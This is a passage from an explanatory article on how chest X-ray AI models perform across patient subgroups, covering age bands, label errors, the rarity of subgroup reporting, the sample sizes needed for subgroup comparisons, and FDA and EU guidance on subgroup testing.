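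The new model raised balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, from 70.0% to 73.2% on 200 test images that other researchers had annotated for pacemakers. Those annotations were not used in training or tuning, so the discovered group stood in for a feature that would have been laborious to label by hand.

The original model's balanced accuracy was also 70% over the whole test set, so by this measure it had no pacemaker gap to close. The gain may not be specific to pacemakers either. The original model finds fewer than half of the enlarged hearts and rarely mistakes a normal heart for an enlarged one, so any change that made it label more images positive would probably raise its balanced accuracy. Scores for the images without pacemakers, before and after, would show whether that happened. With 200 images, a three-point gain could also be due to chance.

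### Age bands in three X-ray collections

Two age bands may be too few to show where a model performs poorly. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, used three bands in three public collections. They trained a network on only the PA images from each collection to recognise five conditions and the absence of any finding, and averaged the AUROC over the six labels.

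| AUROC | Under 40 | 40 to 64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert (Stanford) | 0.597 (19%) | 0.883 (49%) | 0.746 (32%) |
| ChestX-ray14 (Maryland) | 0.851 (32%) | 0.938 (56%) | 0.612 (12%) |
| PadChest (Spain) | 0.682 (6%) | 0.966 (31%) | 0.824 (63%) |

The model did best in the middle band every time, and on CheXpert it did worst in the youngest patients, whom Bissoto and colleagues had grouped with everyone up to 60. The two CheXpert results aren't directly comparable because one covers only cardiomegaly and the other averages six labels. The later model also trained on nearly 179,000 images, compared with about 11,000 for the earlier one.

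Rafferty and Rajan conclude that each age band's score closely follows how well the training data represent that band. The ChestX-ray14 results fit this conclusion, but in PadChest the over-65s supplied 63% of the images and still scored 0.14 below the middle band. Some of these averages also depend partly on very few images. PadChest had only 48 images of pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), so about five would have been in the test set, split between three age bands, yet pneumothorax counts for a sixth of the average.

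Some of the apparent errors in a hidden group like A5 may be errors in the labels. CheXpert's labels come from software that reads the radiologist's report. In the same study, two radiologists re-examined 20 images that the software had labelled as cardiomegaly. One agreed with 10 of the labels and the other with 13. Side views may be especially prone to labelling errors. Such software usually labels a whole examination, so the label on a side view may reflect a judgement that the radiologist made from the front view.

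### Which groups developers report

Some neglected groups are easy to find without an algorithm. Roller, Hahn and colleagues (2025), in *One Size Fits None*, scored a German triage model separately on ambulance records with no patient age, a group that a table of results by age would have left out. The model recognised 67% of the most urgent cases in those records, compared with 86% across all patients.

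But most published tests don't include even a table by age. Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026) reviewed 545 studies of radiology products on the market in *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*. Only 67 gave results by age, and 27 of those didn't say how many patients were in each age band. Studies of chest X-ray products were among the most likely to report results for at least one demographic group, and 30% did. More recent studies were not significantly more likely to do so.

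Walston and colleagues also show how much an average can hide. If a product's overall score is S and a subgroup makes up a share x of the patients, the lowest score the subgroup can have is

1 − (1 − S) / x

which happens when all the errors fall in that subgroup. An overall sensitivity of 84% leaves room for a sensitivity of 66% in women if they make up 47% of the patients, and of zero in an ethnic group that makes up 14%. (Strictly, x is the subgroup's share of the people with the disease.)

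Reporting more subgroups takes larger studies. Measuring a sensitivity of about 90% to within 5 percentage points requires roughly 139 people with the disease in each subgroup. If 10% of patients have the disease, a study comparing the sexes needs about 1,400 men and 1,400 women. By this kind of calculation, 14 of the 21 datasets used in studies of tuberculosis software may be too small for that comparison.

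Public records of approved devices are no more complete. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared 1,357 AI devices, 78% of them in radiology. Bissoto and colleagues cite a 2024 review by Muralidharan and colleagues, in which fewer than 19% of approved devices reported on age subgroups and fewer than 4% on race or ethnicity. According to *Artificial intelligence in cardiology*, that review covered 692 devices and examined whether their public summaries described the patients' demographics. Describing patients' ages is easier than measuring the model's performance in each age group, so 19% is probably an upper limit on the share of devices that gave results by age.

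Newer devices may come with somewhat better descriptions. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports that, of the 168 devices the FDA authorised in 2024, 45.8% had descriptions that included the patients' sex or their race or ethnicity. This information again describes the patients but doesn't show how well the device worked for each group.

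### What the guidelines ask for

TRIPOD+AI, published in 2024, is a guideline for scientific papers on clinical prediction models. It recommends that authors report performance with confidence intervals, including in key subgroups. Authors decide which subgroups are key. The guideline has no legal force over products.

The FDA's draft *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), which the software firm Innolitics reproduces, recommends collecting evidence on whether a device benefits all relevant demographic groups. According to Mondaq's *AI may make your device more efficient*, the draft also recommends testing on data from different sites than the training data and setting out the subgroup analysis in advance in a statistical plan.

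The draft was still not final in late 2026. The FDA had put it on its lower-priority list for the 2026 fiscal year, but in October the agency made finalising it a top priority for the following 12 months (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). The final version will still be a recommendation, whereas the European Union's AI Act is binding. Roller and colleagues point out that the Act requires instructions for high-risk systems to include performance for specific groups, though only "when appropriate".

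A plan written in advance can specify the procedure for finding groups that nobody knows about yet: the second model, the number of groups, the weight γ and the size of gap that requires action. Bissoto and colleagues propose using group discovery in the monitoring that EU law requires once a device is on sale. The manufacturer would find the groups on validation data, assign each new patient to one, and raise an alert if the model had done badly in that group. With groups like A5, many of those alerts would only mean that the model had called the image positive. A manufacturer could avoid this by forming the groups from the images alone.
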